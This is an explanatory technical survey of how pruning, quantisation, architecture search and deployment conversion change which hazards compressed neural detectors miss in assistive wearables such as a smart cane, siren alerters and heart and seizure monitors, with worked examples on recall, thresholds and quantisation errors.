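# Assurance of compressed neural detectors in safety-critical wearables

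## What is a compressed detector, and who depends on one?

A detector is a learned model that reports whether a hazard is present in sensor data, and often where. Some wearable and hand-held aids use detectors to warn people of hazards they cannot perceive, such as an overhanging branch, a siren or a seizure during sleep. The model is often a neural network, which performs many multiplications and additions using coefficients, called weights, learned from examples. A trained network is usually too large or too slow for a small battery-powered chip, so engineers compress it. They remove parts of it, store its numbers less precisely, or have a program search for a small network from the start. Each method can change which hazards the device misses.

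Akarma, Ahmad and Syed (2026), in *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance*, describe a white cane fitted with a camera, a distance sensor and a small computer, a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, at a total cost of about $88. The user carries the cane rather than wears it, but it works under much the same constraints as a wearable. Suppose the user walks towards a table whose top juts into a corridor above the sweep of the cane. The camera captures pictures of 320 by 240 pixels, and the software resizes every third one, rescales its pixel values and passes it to the network. The network, SSD MobileNet V1, is a compact image detector pretrained on a public collection of everyday photographs. It returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. If the table's score exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.50, a speech synthesiser names the obstacle over a Bluetooth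 connection, but if the best score is 0.49, the user hears nothing.

The whole chain takes 300 to 350 milliseconds, during which a person walking at ordinary speed covers 35 to 45 centimetres. The network runs only two or three times a second, so if a table comes into view just after one picture, the software cannot detect it until the next. In the worst case, the user walks about a metre before the speech begins.

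A time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by the travel time of light, controls the vibration motor in the handle without using the network. The pulses become longer and closer together as an obstacle gets nearer. The sensor's beam reaches about two metres and is much narrower than the camera's view. The sensor can detect some obstacles that the network misses, but it shares the network's computer and battery.

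### Why the user cannot perceive the hazard

A blind walker cannot see the table. An ordinary white cane helps only near the ground. In *From White Canes to Edge AI*, Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) note that it leaves its user exposed to low signs, hanging barriers and other objects at head height. They also describe hearing as a second source of spatial awareness, which a constantly talking aid would obstruct.

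Deaf pedestrians have a similar problem with sirens. *A Wearable Assistant Device for the Hearing Impaired* (Chin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrist unit built for them, measuring roughly 4 by 3 by 2.5 centimetres. The software turns a second and a half of sound into three spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy at each pitch over time. Three networks together sort the sound into classes that include human voices, car horns and sirens. If the winning class is a horn or siren, the unit vibrates and shows the name of the sound on a small screen, without applying a separate alarm threshold.

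Labelling a sound correctly is not enough to decide whether to warn the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed a smartphone assistant for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, point out in *UbiHearo* that a horn may be irrelevant to someone indoors but require immediate action from someone crossing a street.

Atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, usually causes no symptoms. *An Edge AI Approach for Low-Power, Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Cinotti, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that runs on a microcontroller and classifies the rhythm from 100 intervals between heartbeats, which took about 78 seconds in the test. If the result is fibrillation, the device sends the electrocardiogram to a physician for confirmation. The device was a bench prototype for a wearable, tested on replayed recordings.

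Some users are asleep or unconscious when they need help. NightWatch, an armband for people with epilepsy, measures movement and heart rate at night and sends its alarm to a base station near a caregiver, because the wearer could not act on it. Krom, Lemmen and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of the NightWatch seizure detection device on the leg* that sudden unexpected death in epilepsy frequently occurs during sleep and often has no witness. Judging by its published description, NightWatch compares its signals with thresholds and does not use a neural network, so it offers evidence about use at night but not about compression. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* lists several neural seizure detectors for small chips, including BrainFuseNet, which combines brain waves, pulse and movement and uses 0.11 millijoules for each inference (one run of the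 network).

These users differ in what they can fall back on. The walker still has the cane and can listen. The person with symptomless fibrillation has no other clue, though the harm seldom follows within seconds. The sleeper depends on a caregiver within reach of the alarm. All of them find it hard to check the device. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), writing about AI assistants in general in *Position*, call this "limited verifiability". Their example is a blind user who hears that a crossing is clear and has no immediate way to confirm it before stepping out. If a detector sounds an alert only when it finds something, its silence is also hard to check, because it may mean a clear path, a missed obstacle or a dead battery. A silent failure is a miss or loss of function that the user cannot tell from the absence of a hazard.

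### Why the network runs on the device

A wearable could send its sensor data to a server and run a full-size network there. Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, gives four reasons to avoid this: the device may have to react at once, protect private data, save the energy of radio transmission, or work without a continuous connection. Reaction time and connection matter most to the walker. Akarma and colleagues put the typical delay of cloud-assisted aids above 500 milliseconds, in which a person walks about 60 centimetres, and warn of poor connections in underground stations and rural areas. Privacy is a concern with any camera that runs all day and records bystanders and the insides of homes.

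The energy argument is less secure than it looks. Cinotti and colleagues conclude that the cellular radio uses most of the energy in their prototype. The radio peaks at 405 milliamperes during an upload, but it averages 61 milliamperes over the upload's 12.6 seconds, while the processor board draws about 95 milliamperes nearly all the time. Their earlier, cloud-based version sent data every two minutes. If each upload used the same charge, that schedule would add only about 7 per cent to the charge used by the board. The radio becomes the main energy user once the processor sleeps between tasks, as it would have to in a finished wearable.

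Running the network locally puts a hard limit on its size. A single-board computer such as the one in the cane has a full operating system and 512 megabytes of working memory, and the cane draws about 2.8 watts at its peak. Smaller wearables use a microcontroller, a chip that combines a modest processor with working memory and permanent storage (flash). *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual limits as a few hundred kilobytes of memory, a clock speed of 40 to 400 megahertz and a power budget on the order of milliwatts. *KAN-Former*, a paper on heart monitoring, treats a chip with 192 kilobytes of working memory and one megabyte of flash as representative of wearables. The cane's network takes up 22.5 megabytes before compression and 4.8 after, so even the compressed version is several times too big for that chip.

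### How engineers make a network smaller

Pruning removes weights, channels or layers from a trained network, usually those that seem to contribute least. Further training often repairs some of the damage. Setting single weights to zero leaves the tables of numbers the same shape, so the chip runs faster only if its circuits or software can skip the zeros. Removing whole channels, each of which is the output of one filter, leaves a smaller ordinary network that needs no special support from the chip but loses everything those filters contributed. *Efficient EEG Seizure Detection Using INT8 Quantization* (Ahlawat, 2026) applies an intermediate scheme to a seizure detector, 2:4 sparsity, which keeps at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. The paper also uses "channel pruning" to mean leaving out some channels of the EEG, the recording of brain waves from electrodes on the scalp.

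Quantisation stores and computes a network's numbers at low precision. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the compressed model commonly uses 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. This cuts memory use to a quarter. According to figures collected by Abushahla and colleagues, a multiplication takes about a twentieth of the energy. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) showed in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* how to run a network using only integer arithmetic, and designed a training procedure to match. They demonstrated the approach on MobileNets, the family that includes the cane's network.

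*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives the standard mapping from a real number x to an integer q with b bits:

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z; 0, 2^b − 1)

The scale s is the distance between two neighbouring levels. The zero-point z is the integer that represents real zero, so zero has no rounding error. The clamp replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above the largest allowed integer with that integer. The original real value is approximately s × (q − z), where q is the stored integer.

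Suppose the values in one layer of a network range from 0 to 6 and are stored as 8-bit unsigned integers. The scale s is then 6/255 = 0.0235, and the zero-point z is 0. Dividing 2.5 by s gives 106.25, which rounds to 106 and represents 2.494, an error of 0.006. The rounding error for values within the range is at most half a step, or about 0.012. Values smaller than half a step, such as 0.01, become 0. A value of 7.2 would need the integer 306, so it is clamped to 255, which represents 6.0. That error is about a hundred times the largest rounding error. For a range from −2 to 4, the scale stays the same and the zero-point becomes 85.

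Engineers set these ranges by range calibration, which means running sample data through the network and recording the values that occur. The simplest rule uses the smallest and largest values, so one outlier can make the range far too wide. If a single value of 60 makes the range ten times wider, 2.5 becomes 2.59 and everything below about 0.12 becomes 0. Other rules minimise the average squared error or cut the range at a chosen percentile, so that rare large values are clamped. A rule that works well on average can still work badly for a rare hazard if the large values come mostly from that hazard and the sample data contain few examples of it.

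Engineers can quantise a network after training it, as the cane's developers did. They can also simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it, which is called quantisation-aware training. The seizure detector in *Energy-Efficient Seizure Detection Suitable for low-power Applications* (2024) combines this method with 4-bit numbers. Four bits give 16 levels, so for a range from 0 to 6 the step between levels is 0.4, compared with 0.0235 for 8 bits.

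Architecture search starts from the limits of the chip. A program proposes many network structures, discards those that do not fit and compares the rest. *ENAS* (2026) states the task as an optimisation: from a set S of candidate structures, find the structure A that has the highest accuracy, subject to

R(A) ≤ R_max, F(A) ≤ F_max, M(A) ≤ M_max

where R is the peak working memory, F the flash and M the number of multiply-and-add operations. The program then trains the winner in full and quantises it to 8 bits, so the method does not replace quantisation. *Personalizing Seizure Detection for Individual Patients by Optimal Selection of EEG Signals* mentions a seizure network from such a search with only about 11,000 parameters. A network of this kind has no larger parent, which makes it harder to say what compression has cost: the full-precision version of the same small network reveals the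 effect of the rounding and nothing about the effect of the size. The objective also deserves attention. Overall accuracy gives the same weight to a missed hazard and a needless warning, and it rewards good results on whatever is common in the data.

### Counting misses and false alarms

A hazard with a warning is a true positive (TP), a hazard without one is a false negative (FN), and a warning without a hazard is a false positive (FP). Two ratios follow:

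recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of hazards that the detector finds. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. For example, a user wears a siren detector for twelve hours, during which 20 emergency vehicles pass. The detector warns of 18 of them and gives 6 warnings when no vehicle is near. Its recall is 18/20, or 0.90, and its precision is 18/24, or 0.75.

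For safety, the unit of counting matters as much as the ratio. An encounter is one meeting between the user and one hazard, however many pictures or sound windows it lasts, and the miss rate is the share of encounters in which the user gets no warning in time to act. The detector in the example has a miss rate of 10 per cent, provided all 18 warnings came early enough. The miss rate per picture can be much lower or higher. A table that stays in view for three seconds gives the cane six to nine chances to detect it, and one early detection is enough. But the pictures resemble each other, so whatever hides the table in one, such as poor light, is likely to hide it in the next.

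The false-alarm rate is the number of warnings without a hazard per hour or per day of wear, here one every two hours. A detector that judges a new 1.5-second window of sound 2,400 times an hour and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless windows would vibrate 24 times an hour, unless its software suppressed repeated warnings. Darvishi therefore treats the threshold and the smoothing over successive windows as parts of the product that need testing along with the network. Lowering the threshold catches some hazards that would otherwise be missed, but it usually adds false alarms too. Recall is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since a device that vibrates all the time has perfect recall.

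### From the original model to the device

Verification checks that a model meets its specification, for example that it answers within 350 milliseconds or reaches a stated recall on a stated set of recordings. Validation checks that the device protects its users in practice. (Machine-learning papers also call examples held back from training "validation" data, but good results on those belong under verification.) A device can pass verification and fail validation without any change to its software. Krom and colleagues had ten NightWatch users wear a second unit on the lower leg. The leg unit registered 21 of the 32 seizures that the upper-arm unit had detected, and eight of the eleven misses came from a single participant. Validation of the smart cane has hardly begun, because its user study tested twelve blindfolded people rather than experienced blind cane users.

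The conclusions a test or proof can support depend on which version of the model it covers. The original model is the trained full-precision network. The compressed model is the network after pruning or quantisation, or the small network found by a search. The deployed model is the program that runs on the wearable's chip, after conversion to the chip's format and with its input processing and thresholds. In the cane, the original model is the 22.5-megabyte network and the compressed model is the 4.8-megabyte one. The deployed model also resizes the pictures, selects every third one and applies the 0.50 threshold.

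Evidence about one link in this chain may not hold for the next. In the heart-rhythm prototype, the original and 8-bit networks both classified 98.0 per cent of test sequences correctly, but the 8-bit network had more than twice the loss (0.177 against 0.081), a measure that penalises confident wrong scores. The scores, which an alarm threshold acts on, had changed even though the verdicts were largely the same. Converting the compressed model for deployment can introduce further errors, and the deployed model takes its input from real sensors instead of stored files. Chin and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent for their sound classifier on a computer and 95.3 per cent on the wearable's board, where a microphone picked up the test sounds from a loudspeaker. Both figures cover voices as well as sirens, so they do not give the miss rate for sirens alone, and the comparison cannot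 separate the effects of the microphone and the board's software.

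## What does a detector miss after compression that it caught before?

Suppose engineers test an obstacle detector for blind walkers on 1,000 recorded hazards, first with the original model and then with the compressed one. Each model catches 900. Recall is 0.90 both times, and a report that gave only this figure would show no loss. A comparison hazard by hazard shows more:

| | Compressed model catches it | Compressed model misses it |
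|---|---|---|
| Original model catches it | 870 | 30 |
| Original model misses it | 30 | 70 |

The compressed model misses 30 hazards that the original caught and catches 30 that the original missed, so the average is unchanged. The new detections don't help a walker who meets one of the hazards the model now misses.

How much this matters depends on what the lost hazards have in common. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hazards are low signs, the original model caught 45 of them, and all 30 losses are among those 45. Recall for low signs then falls from 0.90 to 0.30. If the 30 gains are all among the other 950 hazards, recall for those rises from 0.90 to 0.93, and overall recall stays the same.

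Some disagreement would occur even without compression, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights also differ on some examples. To learn what compression does in general, researchers have to compare many models. (For a single pair in which the losses outnumber the gains, a paired statistical test shows whether chance could explain the difference.)

### Which examples change

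In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues first showed that compression concentrates new errors in certain classes and images. They trained 30 classifiers, networks that name the content of a picture, for each pruning level and quantisation method. Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

They compared 30 compressed networks with 30 uncompressed ones, by class and by image. For each class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, so that a general decline would cancel out, and then tested whether the two groups differed by more than chance at the 5 per cent level. They counted an image as changed if the label most of the compressed networks chose differed from the label most of the uncompressed networks chose.

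| Network | Accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

At a 5 per cent significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would be flagged by chance, so the 58 flagged for 16-bit numbers are little evidence of a real effect. The 2,019 changed images in the same row probably reflect ordinary variation between separately trained networks, since rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network's output. The counts for heavy pruning are far above both of these figures. Some of the flagged classes improved, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

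Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning. This holds when the two methods save similar amounts of memory. Quantising to 8-bit integers saves three quarters of the memory and affected 119 classes, whereas pruning 70 per cent of the weights affected 372. But pruning affected fewer classes when the networks were equally accurate. The 8-bit networks and those with 30 per cent of their weights pruned both scored 76.46 per cent, and pruning affected only 68 classes.

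The researchers then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 of the images without knowing which ones the networks had classified differently after pruning. Of the images whose classification changed, 59 per cent showed several objects that could each have supplied the label, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The official label was wrong, or the picture did not contain enough to support it, for 20 per cent of the images whose classification changed and 9 per cent of the others. The uncompressed networks correctly classified only about 40 per cent of the images whose classification changed at 90 per cent pruning, so many of the changes replaced one error with another. Users of a warning device, though, need warnings about difficult examples, such as a half-hidden branch or a siren behind traffic, as much as about easy ones.

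Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues looked at groups of people in a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Pruning 95 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent, but it raised the share of blond people whom the networks missed from 22.0 to 29.6 per cent.

Accuracy barely moved because most of the test pictures show people who are not blond. The published rates imply that about 13 per cent show blond hair, so a 7.5-point rise in the miss rate lowers accuracy by only about one point. Extra false positives account for the other 0.3 points of the drop. If hazards appeared in only 1 per cent of a camera's pictures, the same rise in the miss rate would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

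Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures, compared with 14 per cent for blond women. After pruning, false positives rose by half among men (from 0.93 to 1.39 per cent) and by 6 per cent among women, and they doubled among older men. Misses, however, rose more for blond women (from 19 to 27 per cent) than for blond men (from 63 to 68 per cent). The original networks already missed most blond men, so they had fewer correct detections to lose. A small drop in recall for a rare hazard can therefore mean that the original model was hardly detecting it.

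### Rare conditions in medical images

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, examined whether all kinds of pruning impair recognition of rare conditions or only some do. The networks classified chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions on a computing cluster, so the evidence comes from medical imaging, not wearables. Both datasets are long-tailed, with a few very common classes and many rare ones. The X-ray set has 44,625 training images without any finding and 88 of its rarest condition, air in the central chest. The skin set has 10,944 images of moles and 203 of dermatofibroma, a benign lump.

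The researchers pruned two architectures (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) in steps of 5 per cent up to 95 per cent, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared four ways of choosing the weights to remove:

- Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero.
- SNIP removes the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the training error.
- GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the signals by which a network learns.
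- Random pruning serves as a baseline.

They measured the result for each condition by its average precision:

AP = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

Here R_k and P_k are the recall and precision at step k as the threshold falls. A high value means that true cases mostly score above false ones. Unlike recall, this value does not depend on a particular alarm threshold.

Under all four pruning methods (SNIP, GraSP, magnitude and random), rarer conditions generally lost a fifth of their average precision at a lower level of pruning than common ones, and had generally lost more of it at 95 per cent pruning, though individual conditions departed from this trend. SNIP preserved the most average precision, while magnitude pruning did well at moderate levels and then collapsed. That ranking is hard to interpret because the researchers trained the SNIP and GraSP networks after pruning but did not train the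 magnitude-pruned and randomly pruned ones any further. Engineers who retrain after magnitude pruning, as they usually would, may see a smaller loss.

Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network develops many overlapping features for a condition it has seen thousands of times but only a few for one it has seen 88 times, so removing any given weight is more likely to destroy something the rare condition depends on. They did not test this explanation directly. The measurements for the rarest conditions are also uncertain. One X-ray class has only 55 test images, so a single image changes its recall by almost two percentage points.

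Developers sometimes inspect heat maps of the image regions that influenced a network's decision. In the study, how much these maps deteriorated depended on the pruning method and was not consistently linked to how common a condition was. Heat maps that look sound therefore cannot replace measuring recall on each rare class.

### Lower scores and lost information

Unlike a classifier, which gives an answer for every picture, a detector reports only what scores at or above its threshold. Compression can therefore cause misses simply by lowering the scores.

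Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, measured this in a detector that finds vessels in satellite images. The application is far from wearables, but the steps are similar. The engineers trained a compact network in floating point, quantised it to 8-bit integers after training and compiled it for an embedded accelerator. They tested both versions on 894 image tiles containing 1,596 vessels. A vessel cut by the edge of a tile counts once in each tile, so there were 1,649 objects to find.

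| At a threshold of 0.30 | Original model | Quantised model |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (%) | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Recall per object (%) | 83.8 | 76.1 |
| Precision (%) | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Missed objects | 267 | 394 |
| False alarms | 236 | 198 |

The quantised model missed 127 more objects than the original. This is a net figure, so it missed at least 127 objects that the original found, and more if it also found some that the original missed. It also gave fewer false alarms, so a tester who judged a wearable mainly by its false alarms might prefer the quantised model despite the extra misses.

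Three quarters of the vessels that both models found scored lower after quantisation. Goudemant and colleagues conclude that the loss comes largely from a shift in the scores rather than from missing information. Developers can correct such a shift by moving the threshold.

For example, a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.30 might score three hazards at 0.80, 0.45 and 0.35, and a harmless shadow at 0.25. If compression multiplies every score by 0.6, the hazards score 0.48, 0.27 and 0.21, and the shadow scores 0.15. At the old threshold, the user gets one warning instead of three. Lowering the threshold to 0.18 restores all three warnings without a false alarm, because the order of the scores has not changed. In general, if compression turns each score s into g(s), where g is an increasing function, moving the threshold from t to g(t) gives the same warnings as before compression.

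Now suppose the third hazard's score falls to 0.12, below the shadow's 0.15. Any threshold low enough to catch this hazard will also produce a warning about the shadow. The compressed model has lost some of the information that separated the two.

In the maritime test, lowering the quantised model's threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 cut the share of missed vessels from 24 to 17 per cent, close to the original model's 16 per cent at 0.30. But an estimated quarter or so of its detections across whole scenes were then false, compared with one in seven for the original model on the test tiles. If quantisation had only shifted the scores, a lower threshold could have restored the original recall without extra false alarms. Average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores, would also have stayed the same, but it fell by 4.7 points. Quantisation evidently shifted the scores and also lost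 some information, which may have included some accuracy in the boxes.

The satellite's operators can accept the lower threshold because a false alarm uses only some transmission capacity. On a wearable, a false alarm distracts the user, who may switch the device off after too many. Developers should still set the threshold again after compression, using recordings that they keep out of the final test, because a threshold carried over from the original model, such as 0.50, may produce different rates of missed events and false alarms on the compressed one.

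### Noise, blur and poor light

A camera worn outdoors at dusk produces noisier pictures than those in most test collections. Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned ImageNet classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs. At 90 per cent pruning, accuracy fell from 69.5 to 64.1 per cent on pictures with altered brightness and from 56.2 to 50.4 per cent on pictures with artificial fog. With impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark pixels over a picture, accuracy fell from 42.2 to 25.3 per cent. That is a loss of about 17 points, compared with 4 points on clean pictures.

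The evidence on quantised detectors is more mixed. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 object detector on a desktop graphics card, using everyday photographs degraded by noise, blur, low contrast or heavy file compression. It measured mean average precision, which averages over the object classes and over increasingly strict rules for how well a box must fit its object.

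On clean pictures, 8-bit quantisation with fixed ranges lowered the smallest network's score from 0.405 to 0.333. Light noise lowered the quantised network's score by a further 29 per cent, to about 0.23, and the full-precision network's by 25 per cent, to about 0.31. Together, quantisation and light noise removed more than two fifths of the full-precision network's score on clean pictures. Blur lowered both networks' scores by about 13 per cent. Low contrast and file compression generally had little effect on either.

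The smallest network's average precision fell from 0.569 to 0.479 even when a box needed to overlap its object by only half. This suggests that the network was failing to find objects or ranking them below false detections. Part of the overall loss could still come from badly fitting boxes, which would matter little to a walker who only needs to know that something is ahead. Average precision also doesn't measure how many more objects a device would miss at its own detection threshold.

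Engineers normally calibrate ranges on clean pictures, and Karimov and colleagues suspected that this step was at fault. They repeated the calibration with a set in which half the pictures were degraded. The results hardly changed for the two smallest networks. Under light noise, the medium network became more sensitive and the large one less sensitive. The largest network's loss under medium noise shrank from 35 to 28 per cent, but its score on clean pictures fell from 0.520 to 0.503. Under light noise, its smaller loss and lower clean score cancelled out, so it scored about 0.455 with either calibration. Adding degraded pictures to the calibration set is therefore not a dependable remedy, least of all for networks small enough for a wearable.

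### Where compression does little harm

Storing numbers as 16-bit floating point barely changed the results in either set of experiments. YOLO12 scores changed by at most 0.0004 and ImageNet accuracy by 0.03 points. However, this format only halves the memory needed, so it suits a device with some memory to spare.

Networks for easy tasks can also be compressed heavily with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in only ten classes, Hooker and colleagues pruned 90 per cent of the weights and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Two classes showed a significant relative change in accuracy. In the hair-colour task, pruning half the weights raised accuracy slightly, to 94.8 per cent. Quantisation to 8 bits changed the usual label of about 2 per cent of the hair-colour pictures, while pruning 90 per cent of the weights changed it for 16 per cent.

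These networks probably had more capacity than their tasks required. A network for a microcontroller has much less spare capacity, even if its task is simple. In the YOLO12 tests, 8-bit quantisation lowered the smallest network's score on clean pictures by 18 per cent and the second-largest network's by 5 per cent. Reassuring results from large networks may therefore not hold for a network already shrunk to fit a wearable.

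### How a search objective determines the losses

Architecture search ranks whole networks by a formula, and whatever the formula leaves out can deteriorate without affecting the ranking. An early example comes from an aid for blind people. Wang and Wong (2019), in *Enabling Computer Vision Driven Assistive Devices for the Visually Impaired*, searched for a network that could run inside OLIV, an assistant that tells its user where a misplaced household item is. The device answers questions and does not warn of hazards, but its developers faced the same conflict between accuracy and size. They varied the width of the network and the resolution of its feature maps, and chose the combination with the highest value of

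Ω = 20 log( a / (p^0.45 × r^0.2) )

where a is the mean average precision over 21 kinds of indoor object, p the number of parameters in millions and r the running time in seconds.

The exponents determine how much accuracy a smaller or faster detector can lose without lowering its score. Halving the number of parameters divides p^0.45 by 1.37, so the score stays the same if the mean average precision falls by 27 per cent, for example from 0.40 to 0.29. Halving the running time offsets a fall of 13 per cent.

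The mean over 21 classes can hide a much larger loss in one class. If every class starts at 0.40 and one falls to zero, the mean drops by less than 5 per cent. A network with 10 per cent fewer parameters could lose one kind of object completely and still get the same score. Nothing suggests that this happened to Wang and Wong's winning network, which was wider than the standard version, but their formula would not have prevented it.

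Prabakaran, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *BioNetExplorer*, searched for networks small enough to classify heart rhythms on a wearable, using electrocardiograms from public databases. For each candidate, their software computes

φ = α × Q + β × (1 − S / S_max)

where Q is a measure of quality such as accuracy or recall, S the storage the network needs and S_max the storage of the largest network under consideration. The developer chooses the weights α and β. A genetic algorithm starts with 30 random structures, recombines the best and repeats this for five generations, which cut the search time to about a ninth.

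One search included ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. The condition was rare in the data, and a large share of the candidate networks had a quality of 0 per cent for it. If the ranking measures quality as accuracy over all recordings, such a network can still rank high because it is small and classifies the common rhythms correctly.

Prabakaran and colleagues also pruned and quantised the networks they had found. One became 53 times smaller and lost about 0.2 per cent in quality. But accuracy at a single threshold was again a poor guide. The researchers plotted recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold for compressed networks of similar accuracy. One network had a much worse curve than compressed networks that had started out smaller. It came from a search for accuracy alone, and had 90 per cent of its weights pruned and the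 rest stored in 3 or 4 bits. Changing the threshold could not restore the information it had lost.

A floor on recall for each class of hazard would prevent the worst of these exchanges. The search then maximises φ only among candidates A for which

R_c(A) ≥ r_c for every hazard class c

where R_c(A) is the candidate's recall on class c and r_c is the lowest value the developers accept. Suppose three networks compete for a place in a blind walker's aid. The test set contains 700 bicycles, 250 tables and 50 overhanging branches, Q is overall recall, S_max is 500 kilobytes and both weights are 0.5. The developers have set each network's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

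| Candidate | Storage (KB) | Bicycles | Tables | Branches | Overall recall | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.924 | 0.56 |
| B | 250 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.921 | 0.71 |
| C | 150 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.908 | 0.80 |

Without a floor, C wins, although it misses 30 of the 50 branches. It would still win if the developers raised the weight on recall to 0.8 and lowered the weight on storage to 0.2. A floor of 0.75 for every class excludes C and makes B the winner, while a floor of 0.85 leaves only A. (With so few branches, the winner's recall is uncertain, and choosing the best of many candidates on the same test data makes it look better than it is.)

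*ENAS*, the 2026 search described earlier, sets hard limits on memory and computation. This avoids part of the problem, because a candidate that already fits within the limits scores no higher for being smaller. But the search still optimizes overall accuracy, so it could also select C if the chip had only 200 kilobytes of memory.

BioNetExplorer lets developers set a minimum for a chosen quality measure but discards the networks that fail it only after the search has ended. Its genetic algorithm may therefore mostly evaluate networks that the developers will reject. The software already scores structures outside the permitted range as zero, and developers could do the same for candidates that fall below a minimum set for a class. If no candidate passes, which could easily happen with a condition as rare in the data as ventricular fibrillation was, the developers need more recordings of it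 or a larger chip.

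## How can the model on the device differ from the model that was tested?

After choosing a compressed network and an alarm threshold, a team must turn them into a program for the wearable's chip. Engineers export the network to a file that the chip's software can read, calibrate the ranges of the network's 8-bit numbers and compile the file for the processor. On the device, other code prepares the sensor data, and the processor runs the network alongside its other tasks. Each step can change which hazards the user hears about, often without an error message. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on automating this work, warns that a model can convert successfully and then return only zeros or numbers in the wrong order. The best-documented failures come from farming, drones and satellites rather than wearables.

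### Export

Exporting a model does not by itself have to change its decisions. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, exported four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used conversion tools. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the original models, on 7,854 images for each image classifier and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier. One tool's default setting, which allows a less precise format to save time, changed up to nine decisions per network. If a strict 32-bit export changes more than an isolated decision, engineers should suspect a fault in the conversion.

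A satellite system probably has such a fault. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which finds damaged buildings by comparing pictures taken before and after a disaster. The mean average precision of its most robust model fell from 57.63 to 54.39 per cent when the model was moved to an embedded graphics processor.

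The researchers attribute the loss to a porting error rather than rounding because the other models on that processor lost less than 0.4 points in the same 16-bit floating-point format. This model is also the only one with a step that shifts the features of one picture to line up with the other.

That step reads values from a grid at positions between −1 and 1. Some software packages place −1 at the centre of the first cell, others at the cell's outer edge. If the two programs use different conventions, features near the border move by up to half a cell. The coarsest grid has 32 cells across 1,024 pixels, so half a cell is 16 pixels, or up to 13 metres on the ground. The researchers consider a mismatch of this kind the likely cause, but they had neither confirmed nor fixed it when they published.

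### One scale for pixels and scores

*CucumberVision at the Edge* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures greenhouse cucumbers. A network called YOLO26n finds the fruit in a picture, and other software estimates its length. The engineers tested several versions on a Raspberry Pi 4, using 50 stored captures of seven cucumbers. Quantising the whole network to 8 bits cut detection time from 1,929 milliseconds to 793. This was the fastest version they tried on that board, but it found no cucumber in any of the 50 captures.

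The network outputs one table, with a row for each candidate object. Some columns hold the box coordinates, from 0 to 640 pixels, and another holds the confidence score, from 0 to 1. The quantisation software used a single scale for the whole table, with levels 7.71 apart. A coordinate of 300 rounds to 39 steps, or 300.7, which is close enough. A score of 0.85 is only 0.11 of a step, so it rounds to 0, as does every other score, and no candidate reaches the detection threshold.

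No choice of range could have preserved both the pixel coordinates and the scores. Representing coordinates up to 640 with 255 steps requires a step of at least 640/255 = 2.51, and a step that large rounds even a score of 1 to 0. Ordinary rounding keeps a score of 0.85 above zero only if the step is less than 1.70, twice the score. (Kaur and colleagues give the limit as 1.63, which would fit a peak score of about 0.815.) But a step just under 1.70 clamps every coordinate above about 433 pixels.

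The step of 7.71 is still about three times the 2.51 needed for coordinates up to 640. Multiplied by 255, it implies a range of 1,966, which Kaur and colleagues do not explain. Even if the software used a signed range centred on zero, the largest value would be about 980, still well above 640. Perhaps the calibration included some weak candidates that the system would normally discard, with boxes extending far outside the picture. The failure would occur whatever the explanation, because even a step of 2.51 is too coarse.

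The engineers repaired the model by leaving its detection head, the final layers that produce the boxes and scores, at 32 bits.

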